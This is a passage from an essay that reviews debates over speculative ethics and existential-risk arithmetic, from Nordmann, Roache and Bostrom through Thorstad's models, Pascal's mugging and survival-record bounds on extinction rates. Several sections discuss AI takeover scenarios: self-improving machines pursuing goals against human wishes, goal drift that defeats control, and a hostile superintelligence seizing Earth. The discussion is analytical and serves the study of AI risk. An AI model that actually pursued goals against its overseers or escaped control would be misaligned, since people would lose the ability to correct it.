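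The comparison is unfair. The tests are for people who have already decided that higher intelligence would be bad, and it is reasonable to ask them why. Someone who thinks only that enhancement is too remote to worry about can ignore both tests. Nordmann also concedes in a footnote that his criticism doesn't straightforwardly apply to the second one. He has a better case against Bostrom and Ord's suggestion that removing a bias sometimes improves judgement more than gathering facts does. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, gives a good example of why facts matter. Philosophers can ask whether a surgeon should have to take a perfectly safe pill that cures fatigue, and learn something about professional duties. But a medical college can't rely on their answer when deciding what to advise about modafinil, an existing wakefulness drug, because modafinil has side effects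 and doesn't affect everyone in the same way.

The other passage, from an essay Bostrom published in 2006, is about AI. He wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so anyone who describes the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false". Bostrom had used almost the same words in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, where he introduced them by arguing that neither the scariness of machine intelligence nor the failure of some past predictions is a good reason to conclude that it will never exist.

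Nordmann says that in this passage Bostrom infers equal probability from a lack of certainty, and he paraphrases the argument as saying that whatever we can't be sure is impossible deserves to be taken seriously. The first charge is wrong, because Bostrom gives no odds. The paraphrase is closer, but it leaves out the words "could well". A meteorite could hit your house tomorrow, but nobody would say that one could well do so. Bostrom was claiming that human-level AI by 2050 had a substantial probability, and he supports the claim here only by rejecting reasons to doubt it. Nordmann was right to ask for more support. But people planning for 2050 had to assume something about AI, and those who assumed it wouldn't reach human level by then had no better evidence.

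### Roache's reply and the plea for less speculation

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who worked at FHI, answered Nordmann in 2008. According to King and colleagues, her main argument was that ethicists should consider possible futures, including unlikely ones. She reasoned that some possible futures contain great harms or great benefits, and that people should identify these so that they can avoid the harms and pursue the benefits. Doing so requires ethical judgement. If ethicists consider only present problems, she argued, scientists will choose what to develop without moral guidance, and ethicists will deal with the consequences only afterwards.

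Roache points out that people had to imagine carbon capture before anyone could decide whether to develop it. King and colleagues answer that carbon capture responds to global warming, a present problem, but they accept that looking for solutions may require speculation. Their main criticism is that ethicists can't use her argument to decide which possibilities to study. There are far too many to examine them all, and some selection by likelihood seems unavoidable.

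One of Roache's examples is a child trapped in a cave. Most people would want to send a rescue team even if the child were very unlikely to be alive, so a low probability alone doesn't settle what to do. King and colleagues add other children in other caves and argue that, if there aren't enough rescuers, they should go first to the caves where they are most likely to succeed. This is correct when each cave holds one child. But suppose one cave holds 100 children with a 5% chance of rescue, and another holds a single child with a 50% chance. The expected number of lives saved is 5 in the first cave and 0.5 in the second. The number of people at stake matters as well as the odds, so it is hard to dismiss warnings about extinction merely because extinction is unlikely.

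The dispute over antibiotics ended closer to agreement. Roache argued that the problem of a future without working antibiotics deserves attention before it arrives. King and colleagues replied that resistance is already a problem, since resistant staphylococcus reportedly raised deaths by 33% in two influenza seasons. But they conceded that preparing for total resistance would be right even if resistance did no harm today. They took a middle position, giving speculative problems a place in ethics but weighing them against current ones.

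In 2003 a group in Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports on the subject. They thought too much of this work was about distant visions, because the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology had been the first to call for ethical debate. In their view, philosophers who accepted the invitation made the visions look more credible.

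Roache and others had argued that raising some irrelevant concerns does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this ignores the value of the other work ethicists could have done. They recommend more scrutiny of the promises people make about a technology, and they want ethicists to discuss particular nanotechnologies, such as antibacterial surfaces, instead of a coming industrial revolution.

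This brought Nordmann closer to Roache than he may have intended. In 2007 he had thought it unimportant to distinguish better scenarios from worse ones, because an ethicist could look at research already being funded. The 2009 article treats deciding which predictions are plausible enough to deserve attention as a central difficulty, and nobody can judge whether a prediction is plausible without considering it. Similarly, Brey (2012) says in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* that ethicists who speculate freely may study the wrong issues, but that they also need to avoid holding back too much.

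### The case from the history of AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine of roughly human ability might improve itself to vastly greater ability within days or even minutes, and then pursue its goals regardless of what people wanted. Edward Moore Geist, a historian at Stanford, reviewed the book for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015). He said the book offered an unworkable solution to a problem that probably doesn't exist. He thought such an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence, and that sixty years of AI research was evidence against it.

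His first case is the General Problem Solver, a program by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell from the late 1950s. A user described a starting point, a goal and the permitted moves, and the program searched for moves that led closer to the goal. It could solve logic puzzles and prove theorems in geometry, and its makers tried to get it to improve itself. But it was bad at practical problems, which people can rarely describe so completely. Researchers concluded that a program's power came mainly from the knowledge it contained, and much less from its method of reasoning. If so, Geist argues, a machine couldn't become superintelligent just by refining its own reasoning.

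In the 1970s and early 1980s Douglas Lenat tried to build more knowledge into a program called EURISKO, which could rewrite its own concepts and its rules for finding new rules. Lenat gave it the rules of a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It won the national tournament in 1981 with a fleet that experienced players had laughed at, and when the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a different strategy. But most of its ideas were useless, and Lenat had to discard them. He gave himself 60% of the credit. He also had to restrict how the program could change itself, because some of the changes damaged it.

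Geist's third piece of evidence is mathematical. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had shown that even simple-looking systems for representing knowledge could, in the worst case, take exponentially longer to answer a question as their knowledge grew. He concludes that extra knowledge and computing power bring diminishing returns.

These cases weaken the idea of an overnight leap more than the idea of dangerous AI. Geist himself says the obstacles don't prevent human-level AI. The mathematical results are about worst cases, and as he notes, people get round such problems with fallible rules of thumb, which machines can use too. He also infers from EURISKO that a machine that keeps inventing new concepts will probably change the meaning of its goals, so that Bostrom's plan of giving it safe goals at the start would fail. Researchers can now test how AI models treat their goals, but if Geist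 was right, powerful AI would be harder to control than Bostrom hoped.

Geist ridiculed a scenario in which a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, without experiments, and uses the knowledge to build tiny machines. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. Geist was right that knowledge matters, because AlphaFold's developers had trained it on a large archive of structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. But those scientists didn't have to repeat their measurements to train it.

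### When a low probability is enough

Geist wanted extraordinary evidence from those who raise the alarm, but in the same year FHI's Stuart Armstrong put the burden of proof on those who dismiss it. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?*, Armstrong (2015) wrote that people need to consider the risk seriously unless there is clear evidence that intelligent machines pose no threat.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) gives the fullest argument for Armstrong's side. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote it in reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals already apply this principle to chest pains. They examine many people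 who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong proof before they convict, because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid. In both cases, who has to prove what depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

A hypothetical calculation shows how small a probability of danger can justify a study. Suppose that a study costs $10 million, that the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and that if the danger is real, the study would reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. The study would then save an expected $1 trillion if the danger is real, so it is worth paying for if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1 in 100,000. This result depends heavily on the assumed ten-point reduction. If nobody knows enough about a threat for a study to help, even an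 enormous potential loss doesn't justify the expense.

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that cold weather might make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. The engineers had no large set of past launches to rely on either, so Price thinks the lack of measured frequencies is no excuse for ignoring experts on AI.

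But the engineers had built the rockets and could point to the part that would fail. Price acknowledges that expertise was much clearer in their case. His other comparison, with commercial flights, is weaker. He calculates about one serious accident per 10 million flights and suggests that figure as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could threaten the species. Airlines operate roughly 36 million flights a year, whereas humanity will develop advanced AI only once, and we can infer little from a risk per flight about how much risk to tolerate from a whole technology.

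One objection is that the principle would forbid almost everything. In one version of this problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, someone describes a disaster so large that even a minute probability of it seems to oblige us to do what they say. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but answers that people should rely on experts to filter such claims, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

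In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson offers a way to screen arguments that depends less on estimated probabilities. He calls an argument that rests only on what could happen a "mere possibility argument". Some of these arguments are sound. If a visitor to a weapons factory jokingly puts a newly made pistol to his head, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. But almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, and usually the opposite is conceivable too. As a mere possibility, a vaccine could cause autism, but it could equally prevent it. Hansson therefore looks for a plausible mechanism by which the harm would come about, and for evidence that bears on it.

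Roache had mentioned the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Hansson notes that physicists could answer this fear because particles from space with at least as much energy constantly hit the planet. The fear was investigated and ruled out, as Price would recommend. But raising an alarm can do lasting harm. Biologists paused some experiments on modified DNA in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on safeguards in 1975, yet decades later activists still described genetic modification as new and potentially disastrous.

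Hansson's requirement and Price's principle are compatible. People who raise an alarm should explain how the disaster could happen, and people who want to dismiss it need a reason strong enough for the size of the possible loss. Bostrom's sentence about 2050 didn't describe any danger. By the time Price wrote, prominent AI researchers were describing a mechanism, in which a capable system finds a harmful way to achieve the goal people gave it. That was enough to justify research, but it didn't show how likely the disaster was or what governments should do about it.

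### Two of Nordmann's examples after twenty years

Nordmann's paper includes two forecasts that people can now compare with events. One comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands for a machine. In 2002 paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, such devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann thought the writers had misapplied Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

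The arithmetic supports him, because the date in the minutes fits the history of computer chips better than the history of the devices. People speak at roughly 160 words a minute, or about 7,700 bits at Nordmann's eight bits per letter. The patients' speed had grown twentyfold in four years, and at that pace it would have matched speech by about 2013. If it had instead risen by the same number of bits each year, it would have reached only about 22 letters a minute by 2020. But doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, takes 40 bits a minute to 5,120 by 2020, or a little over 100 words a minute.

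The forecast was wrong about 2020, though not by many years. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a paralysed man had written 90 characters a minute, about 18 words, by imagining that he was writing by hand. In 2023 the same group decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, and Edward Chang's group in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute with another patient. Both speeds were between a third and a half of that of natural speech. With large vocabularies, both systems got about one word in four wrong, and these results came from only a handful of research patients.

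Nordmann's deeper argument was that a thought has meaning and nobody knew whether meanings could be located in a single brain, so no trend led from spelling devices to the communication of thoughts. His premise may well be right, but the engineers' systems can produce sentences without identifying what a thought means, because they detect the signals that would normally move the hand, lips and tongue.

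The privacy of thoughts, which Nordmann and Rip gave as an example of a distracting topic, has also become a practical question. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that patients only imagined saying, and tested a safeguard that kept the decoder locked until the patient thought of a password. This is still far from reading a mind at will, and it doesn't show that ethicists should have put the subject first in 2009, when surgeons were already treating patients with deep-brain stimulation.

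Bostrom's statement about AI, which was only that it was risky to assume there would be no human-level AI by 2050, has held up much better. By late 2026 AI agents often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. These systems still do some ordinary professional work badly, so people can argue about whether they count as human-level. But with 24 years left, the assumption Bostrom warned against looks much worse than it did in 2006, and Nordmann was wrong to use human-level AI as an example of something incredible.

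This success doesn't show that Bostrom had good evidence in 2006. Someone who takes every conceivable technology seriously will be right about some. The same discussions included molecular manufacturing and greatly extended lifespans, and neither has arrived. To judge the method, someone would have to list the forecasts people made with it before knowing how they turned out, then count the failures as well as the successes. Likewise, the missed date for brain-computer interfaces shows that borrowing a growth rate from computer chips was a mistake in that case, but not that every extrapolation fails.

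Nordmann held that ethicists could recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether it guided research that someone was already funding. DeepMind opened in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, both with the stated aim of building general AI, so ethicists following his rule could have taken up the subject at about the time Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. They would have started later than FHI, but years before the systems of 2026 existed.

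## Calculations with very large numbers of future people

By Price's principle, a bad enough disaster deserves attention even if it is very unlikely, so it matters how bad extinction would be. In *Astronomical Waste*, published two years before FHI opened, Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate how many people will never live if humanity dies out or is slow to leave the Earth. Sandberg calls the paper foundational, and it prompted FHI's later work on how large the future could be.

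### Speed against safety

Bostrom begins with wasted energy. Stars are shining on empty planets, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with good lives. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, from three figures:

- the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros);
- a planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second;
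- simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives the number of simulated people who could live at once, 10³⁸. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star and still gets a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

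Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", even though these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people now could hasten or delay the settlement of space by years or decades at most. If a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years, raising its chance of ever existing by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or 10 million years, which is about the delay that Bostrom thought such an improvement would justify.

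The number of people cancels out of this comparison because delay and extinction both lose years at the same enormous population. That leaves only the durations, and 10 million years is a million times longer than a ten-year delay. Safety matters more than speed even if both figures are badly wrong, which is why Sandberg cites the paper as a demonstration of FHI's method of settling questions with rough numbers.

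The method is less reliable when the alternative is giving someone a mosquito net. The net helps a person alive today, so the size of the future population no longer cancels out of the comparison. The result then depends on whether all those future people would really live and whether failing to create them is a loss.

Bostrom reckoned that, for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. He added that such a person might still have an astronomical stake in the future if people now alive had even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy it. But because they are getting older, this person would have to weigh speed against safety. Putting safety above everything else therefore depends on an ethical view, which Bostrom named and did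 not present as a finding.

### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad, who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, granted Bostrom the ethics and questioned the expected length of the future. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and in every century there is the same chance, *r*, that humanity dies out. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of the series:

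*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, this comes to 0.8*v*/0.2, or 4*v*. Humanity can expect four more centuries' worth of value, not billions of years' worth.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises from 80% to 82%, so the future is worth 0.82*v*/0.2, or 4.1*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, so even removing the risk completely adds only one century's worth of value. That is a great deal of good, but a typical donor can't remove a tenth of the risk. If a century contains 10 billion lives, removing a trillionth of this century's risk would add the value of a hundredth of one life.

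The gain doesn't depend on the level of risk. At 2% per century the future is worth 49*v*, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth makes it 49.1*v*, the same gain as before. The expected future is longer, but a tenth of a smaller risk is a smaller reduction, and the two effects cancel. If the cut is instead a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism about the risk makes it less valuable. One percentage point is worth 0.5*v*, or 50 years, when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05*v*, or five years, when it is 20%. Bostrom's figure for one percentage point was 10 million years, because he assumed that people who avoided disaster would last about as long as the galaxies.

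This is awkward for longtermists, many of whom stress how dangerous the present is. Ord puts the existential risk over the coming century at one in six, and participants at a 2008 FHI conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100. Thorstad tested whether several changes to the model would restore Bostrom's conclusion. The cut from 20% to 18% is worth 0.5*v* if the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number. If the action somehow reduces the risk by a tenth in this century and every future one, it is worth five-ninths of *v*.

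### If the danger soon passes

Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if later centuries are much safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation is in most danger just after it invents technology powerful enough to destroy it, and that civilisations that survive this "time of perils" become much safer. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. People who survive this century can then expect 9,999 more centuries. The future is worth 8,000*v*, and the same cut from 20% to 18% raises it to 8,200*v*. This gain of 200*v* is 2,000 times the gain when the risk is the same in every century.

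The result depends on how soon the danger passes and how far it falls. Using Thorstad's formula, the cut is worth:

| Centuries at 20% risk, including this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 20 | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, but nobody has tested their assumptions. One assumes that the risk stays at 20% for ever, and the other that it falls by a factor of 2,000 within a century. The second also assumes that the risk then stays low. If it returned to 20% in every tenth century, the gain would shrink from 200*v* to about 1*v*.

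Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a fall. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. He answers that even a world government would have limited effect, because several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as their governments do. The second comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was an intern at FHI. In the model, rich people gain little from consuming more and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk can fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from technology, including technology meant for safety. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth.

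The third reason is that people will settle other planets. Thorstad accepts that this would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would probably be a threat to settlers on Mars too.

These are good objections, but Thorstad doesn't address the argument that matters most to many longtermists. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting one capable authority in charge of managing all the other risks. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* and sets it aside as too complicated for one paper.

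### Thorstad's three mistakes

Thorstad developed his criticism in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), first circulated as a working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over all of them. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸. But this calculation holds only if the reduction is in the total risk over 10 million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. This is again the dispute about the time of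 perils, because if later generations did keep the risk far below one in 10 million per century, reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would be worth about what Bostrom claimed.

The second mistake is to treat one danger as the only one. In 2017 Piers Millett and FHI's Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming that a population of 10 billion would otherwise survive for a million years. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. When Thorstad included other risks, for a total of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because people saved from a biological catastrophe might die of something else. When he also assumed that the money would reduce biological risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health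 charities can save a year of life for about $100. But in the most alarming of the three models, the cost with both corrections is only $250 to $1,000, and many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. Thorstad's corrections weaken the claim that biosecurity is a far better buy than malaria nets, but not the ordinary case for spending on it.

The third mistake is to assume that the population will grow to fill whatever space it has. William MacAskill illustrated the future with five million stick figures, each standing for 10 billion people. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears assumed instead that birth rates would settle at 1.66 children per woman, and calculated that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, or two to three stick figures.

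Thorstad applies the same idea to space travel. Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares a grant that reduces extinction risk with one that is certain to improve health now, assuming that people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The first grant does better if the long-run risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumes instead that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on. They would then spread 20 times more slowly and occupy a region 8,000 times smaller at any given date, so the risk would have to be below about 0.15% per century for the first grant to do better.

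Thorstad's use of demography assumes that a trend in birth rates will hold for centuries, and Popper's warning about trends applies to critics of longtermism as much as to longtermists. *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025) started a discussion of his work on the EA Forum, a website for people who want to do good as effectively as possible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented there. He expects natural selection to raise fertility eventually, and some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, which wouldn't depend on birth rates. Mathers noted that Thorstad had probably looked harder for errors that inflate longtermist estimates than for errors that shrink them.

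### How longtermists have replied

Some replies question the constant risk in Thorstad's first model. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, distinguishes dangers that persist, such as asteroids, from those that come with a single transition. If people build a superintelligence and survive, they don't necessarily face the same danger again every century. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom, on why other dangers should fade too. For example, he expects cheap detection and sterilisation to defeat engineered diseases. Hansson asked for mechanisms like these, but they can't show on their own that the risk will fall to 0.01%.

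Longtermists also argue that they don't need to show that the stakes are extremely high. According to Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, even a 1% chance is enough. In support, he cites Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning that risk calculations can be mistaken. If Thorstad's first model implies that a long future is almost impossible, the chance that the model is wrong may matter more than its result.

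Using the figures above, suppose there is a 99% probability of permanent danger and a 1% probability of safety after this century, with a later risk of 0.01%. The cut is then worth 0.99 × 0.1*v* + 0.01 × 200*v*, or about 2.1*v*, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. That case contributes more than half the value unless its probability is below about one in 2,000. Few people could defend being so sure that the danger will never pass, but nobody has a measured basis for the 1% either. When a reader asked why *Extinction risk and longtermism* put the chance of lasting safety at 5% or 10%, and not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that this was "just my subjective judgement".

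Another objection is that the value of a century may not stay constant. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that a civilisation using much more of the Sun's energy could make each century at least a billion times as valuable as this one. If that happened from the next century onwards, the cut from 20% to 18% would be worth about 80 million *v*, even if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century. Thorstad agreed that constant value was an unrealistic assumption and invited the commenter to work out a better model. A very large answer therefore requires either a time of perils or extremely rapid growth, and both are untested assumptions.

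In the discussion that Mathers started, the economist Philip Trammell pointed to a case that needs less guesswork. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had argued that money for tracking asteroids does more good in the long term than the best health charity does in the short term. Trammell thought this argument had already answered another of Thorstad's papers, on how many decisions longtermism should govern, but said he was not defending longtermism itself. Other participants replied that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, where the effects are much harder to predict than an asteroid's orbit.

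### Pascal's mugging

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), goes further than Chappell. It accepts that Thorstad's first two corrections might make reducing extinction risk 100 times less valuable, but argues that this hardly matters when the future might contain 10⁵² people. If that figure has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸, and reducing extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would save 10²⁸ lives. By this reasoning, almost no evidence against a vast future could change the decision.

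*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) had already shown where such reasoning can lead. It is a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun, and Bostrom credited the name to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less likely the mugger is to have it. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. He values the wallet at one happy day, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one, and he hands it over.

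Anyone who maximises expected value without limit seems to be vulnerable to this trick, since the mugger can always name a bigger prize. Dylan Balfour (2020), a philosopher at Edinburgh, presents a version without magic in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. His mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future.

One solution is to say that the probability must shrink as the promised reward grows, as Pascal did when the mugger offered money. Chappell is inclined to treat muggers this way, but finds the stakes of extinction much more credible. Bentham's Bulldog rejects the solution, because anyone who gives even a small probability to the idea that the odds don't shrink fast enough still faces the same problem. The blogger is willing to let tiny chances of infinite value outweigh everything else. A commenter pointed out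 that almost any action has some chance of leading to infinite value, in which case every option has the same infinite expected value and there is no way to choose between them by comparing expected values.

Other philosophers would ignore probabilities below some threshold. That defeats the mugger's argument, but it also lets a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, even though together they are likely to cause it.

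Longtermists most often answer that the probabilities aren't tiny, because a one-in-six risk of disaster this century is far greater than one in 10 quadrillion. But a donor needs the probability that a particular donation prevents the disaster, which may be one in 100 million or less. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* compares such donations to voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, yet many people think voting is worthwhile because the result affects millions.

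The comparison with voting is fair where people understand how small contributions add up. Officials count votes, and a vote for a candidate can't normally help the opponent. Another telescope improves the search for asteroids just as predictably. But longtermists disagree about which spending on AI reduces the danger and which increases it, as one participant in Mathers's discussion observed. A donor who thinks a grant has one chance in 100 million of preventing extinction, and about the same chance of causing it, has no reason to make the grant, however many people the future might hold.

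## Arguments from survival records and from our place in history

Thorstad and the longtermists all need an estimate of extinction risk for their calculations, but nobody can get one by counting past human extinctions, because there have been none. FHI's researchers worked on two other ways to estimate the risk. One applies ordinary statistics to how long humans have survived. The other starts from a single person's place in the order of human births and is much closer to pure philosophy.

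### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate how large the natural risk of extinction could be. The survival record covers unknown natural dangers as well as known ones, since any of them could have ended the species. Adding up the separate risks from asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars could omit some dangers.

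The model resembles Thorstad's but uses years instead of centuries. If the chance of extinction is *r* each year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, they would have had one chance in ten, so the true risk is probably lower still. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about two million years old. Counting from its origin lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century, which is close to Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks.

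One chance in ten is a fairly weak standard. Someone with good independent evidence for a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 could reply that humans had been lucky, since they would still have had about a 2% chance of surviving this long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked for such evidence and didn't find it. Even the highest estimate they cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, is well below their limits for *Homo sapiens*. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, an average of one every 30 million years.

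Volcanoes were the hardest case for the limit. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years, a rate that would exceed the 1-in-87,000 limit if each eruption could kill everyone. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. The authors had said in advance that a known danger with too high a rate could falsify their limit, so this part of FHI's work meets the demand for testability.

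### Why only survivors can do the calculation

This method may be biased, because anyone who does the calculation will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the world was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would leave no observers. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written in 2005 that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long can't even rule out that something typically sterilises planets like ours every thousand years.

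Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. They added a second event to the model, the point at which humans become able to study their own past, and tried four assumptions about its timing. In the simplest version, the event has the same chance of happening every year, and the limits on the extinction rate change by less than a factor of two even if the event would normally take billions of years.

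This is because a dangerous world leaves little time to develop science. Suppose humans typically die out after 1,000 years but typically need a million years to develop science. Nearly all such populations would die out first. The few that succeeded would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, and would look back on a short history. People who look back on 200,000 years therefore probably don't live in such a world.

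This reasoning fails if science can't arrive early. If it always takes exactly 200,000 years, every population that develops it will have a survival record of that length, however great the danger. The authors think a timetable this rigid is implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development evidently varied greatly.

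Thomas (2024), a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, has since argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there was nothing to correct. He considers a woman who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide. She catches only big fish, but her catch is no evidence about small ones, which the net can't hold. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, though, the size of the holes would be evidence that the pond contained no small fish. Thomas thinks our late position in history is similar evidence that fatal disasters are rare, because life is more likely to last this long if they are. He calculates that this effect cancels the bias that worried Bostrom and his colleagues.

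The dispute makes little difference to the estimate of natural risk, because the original limits stand if Thomas is right and probably need only a small adjustment if he is wrong.

### Dangers without a long record

None of this applies to new technology, because nearly all of those 200,000 years passed without it. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. By the same formula and one-chance-in-ten standard, that record rules out only yearly extinction risks above roughly 3%, and at that rate humanity would have about a 6% chance of surviving a century.

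Some dangers are partly natural. A new disease might once have killed a single isolated population, but air travel could now spread it everywhere. The survival record still helps somewhat in judging these dangers. Anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year has to explain how modern conditions made that risk at least 14 times higher than it was for our ancestors, or 870 times higher by the strictest limit.

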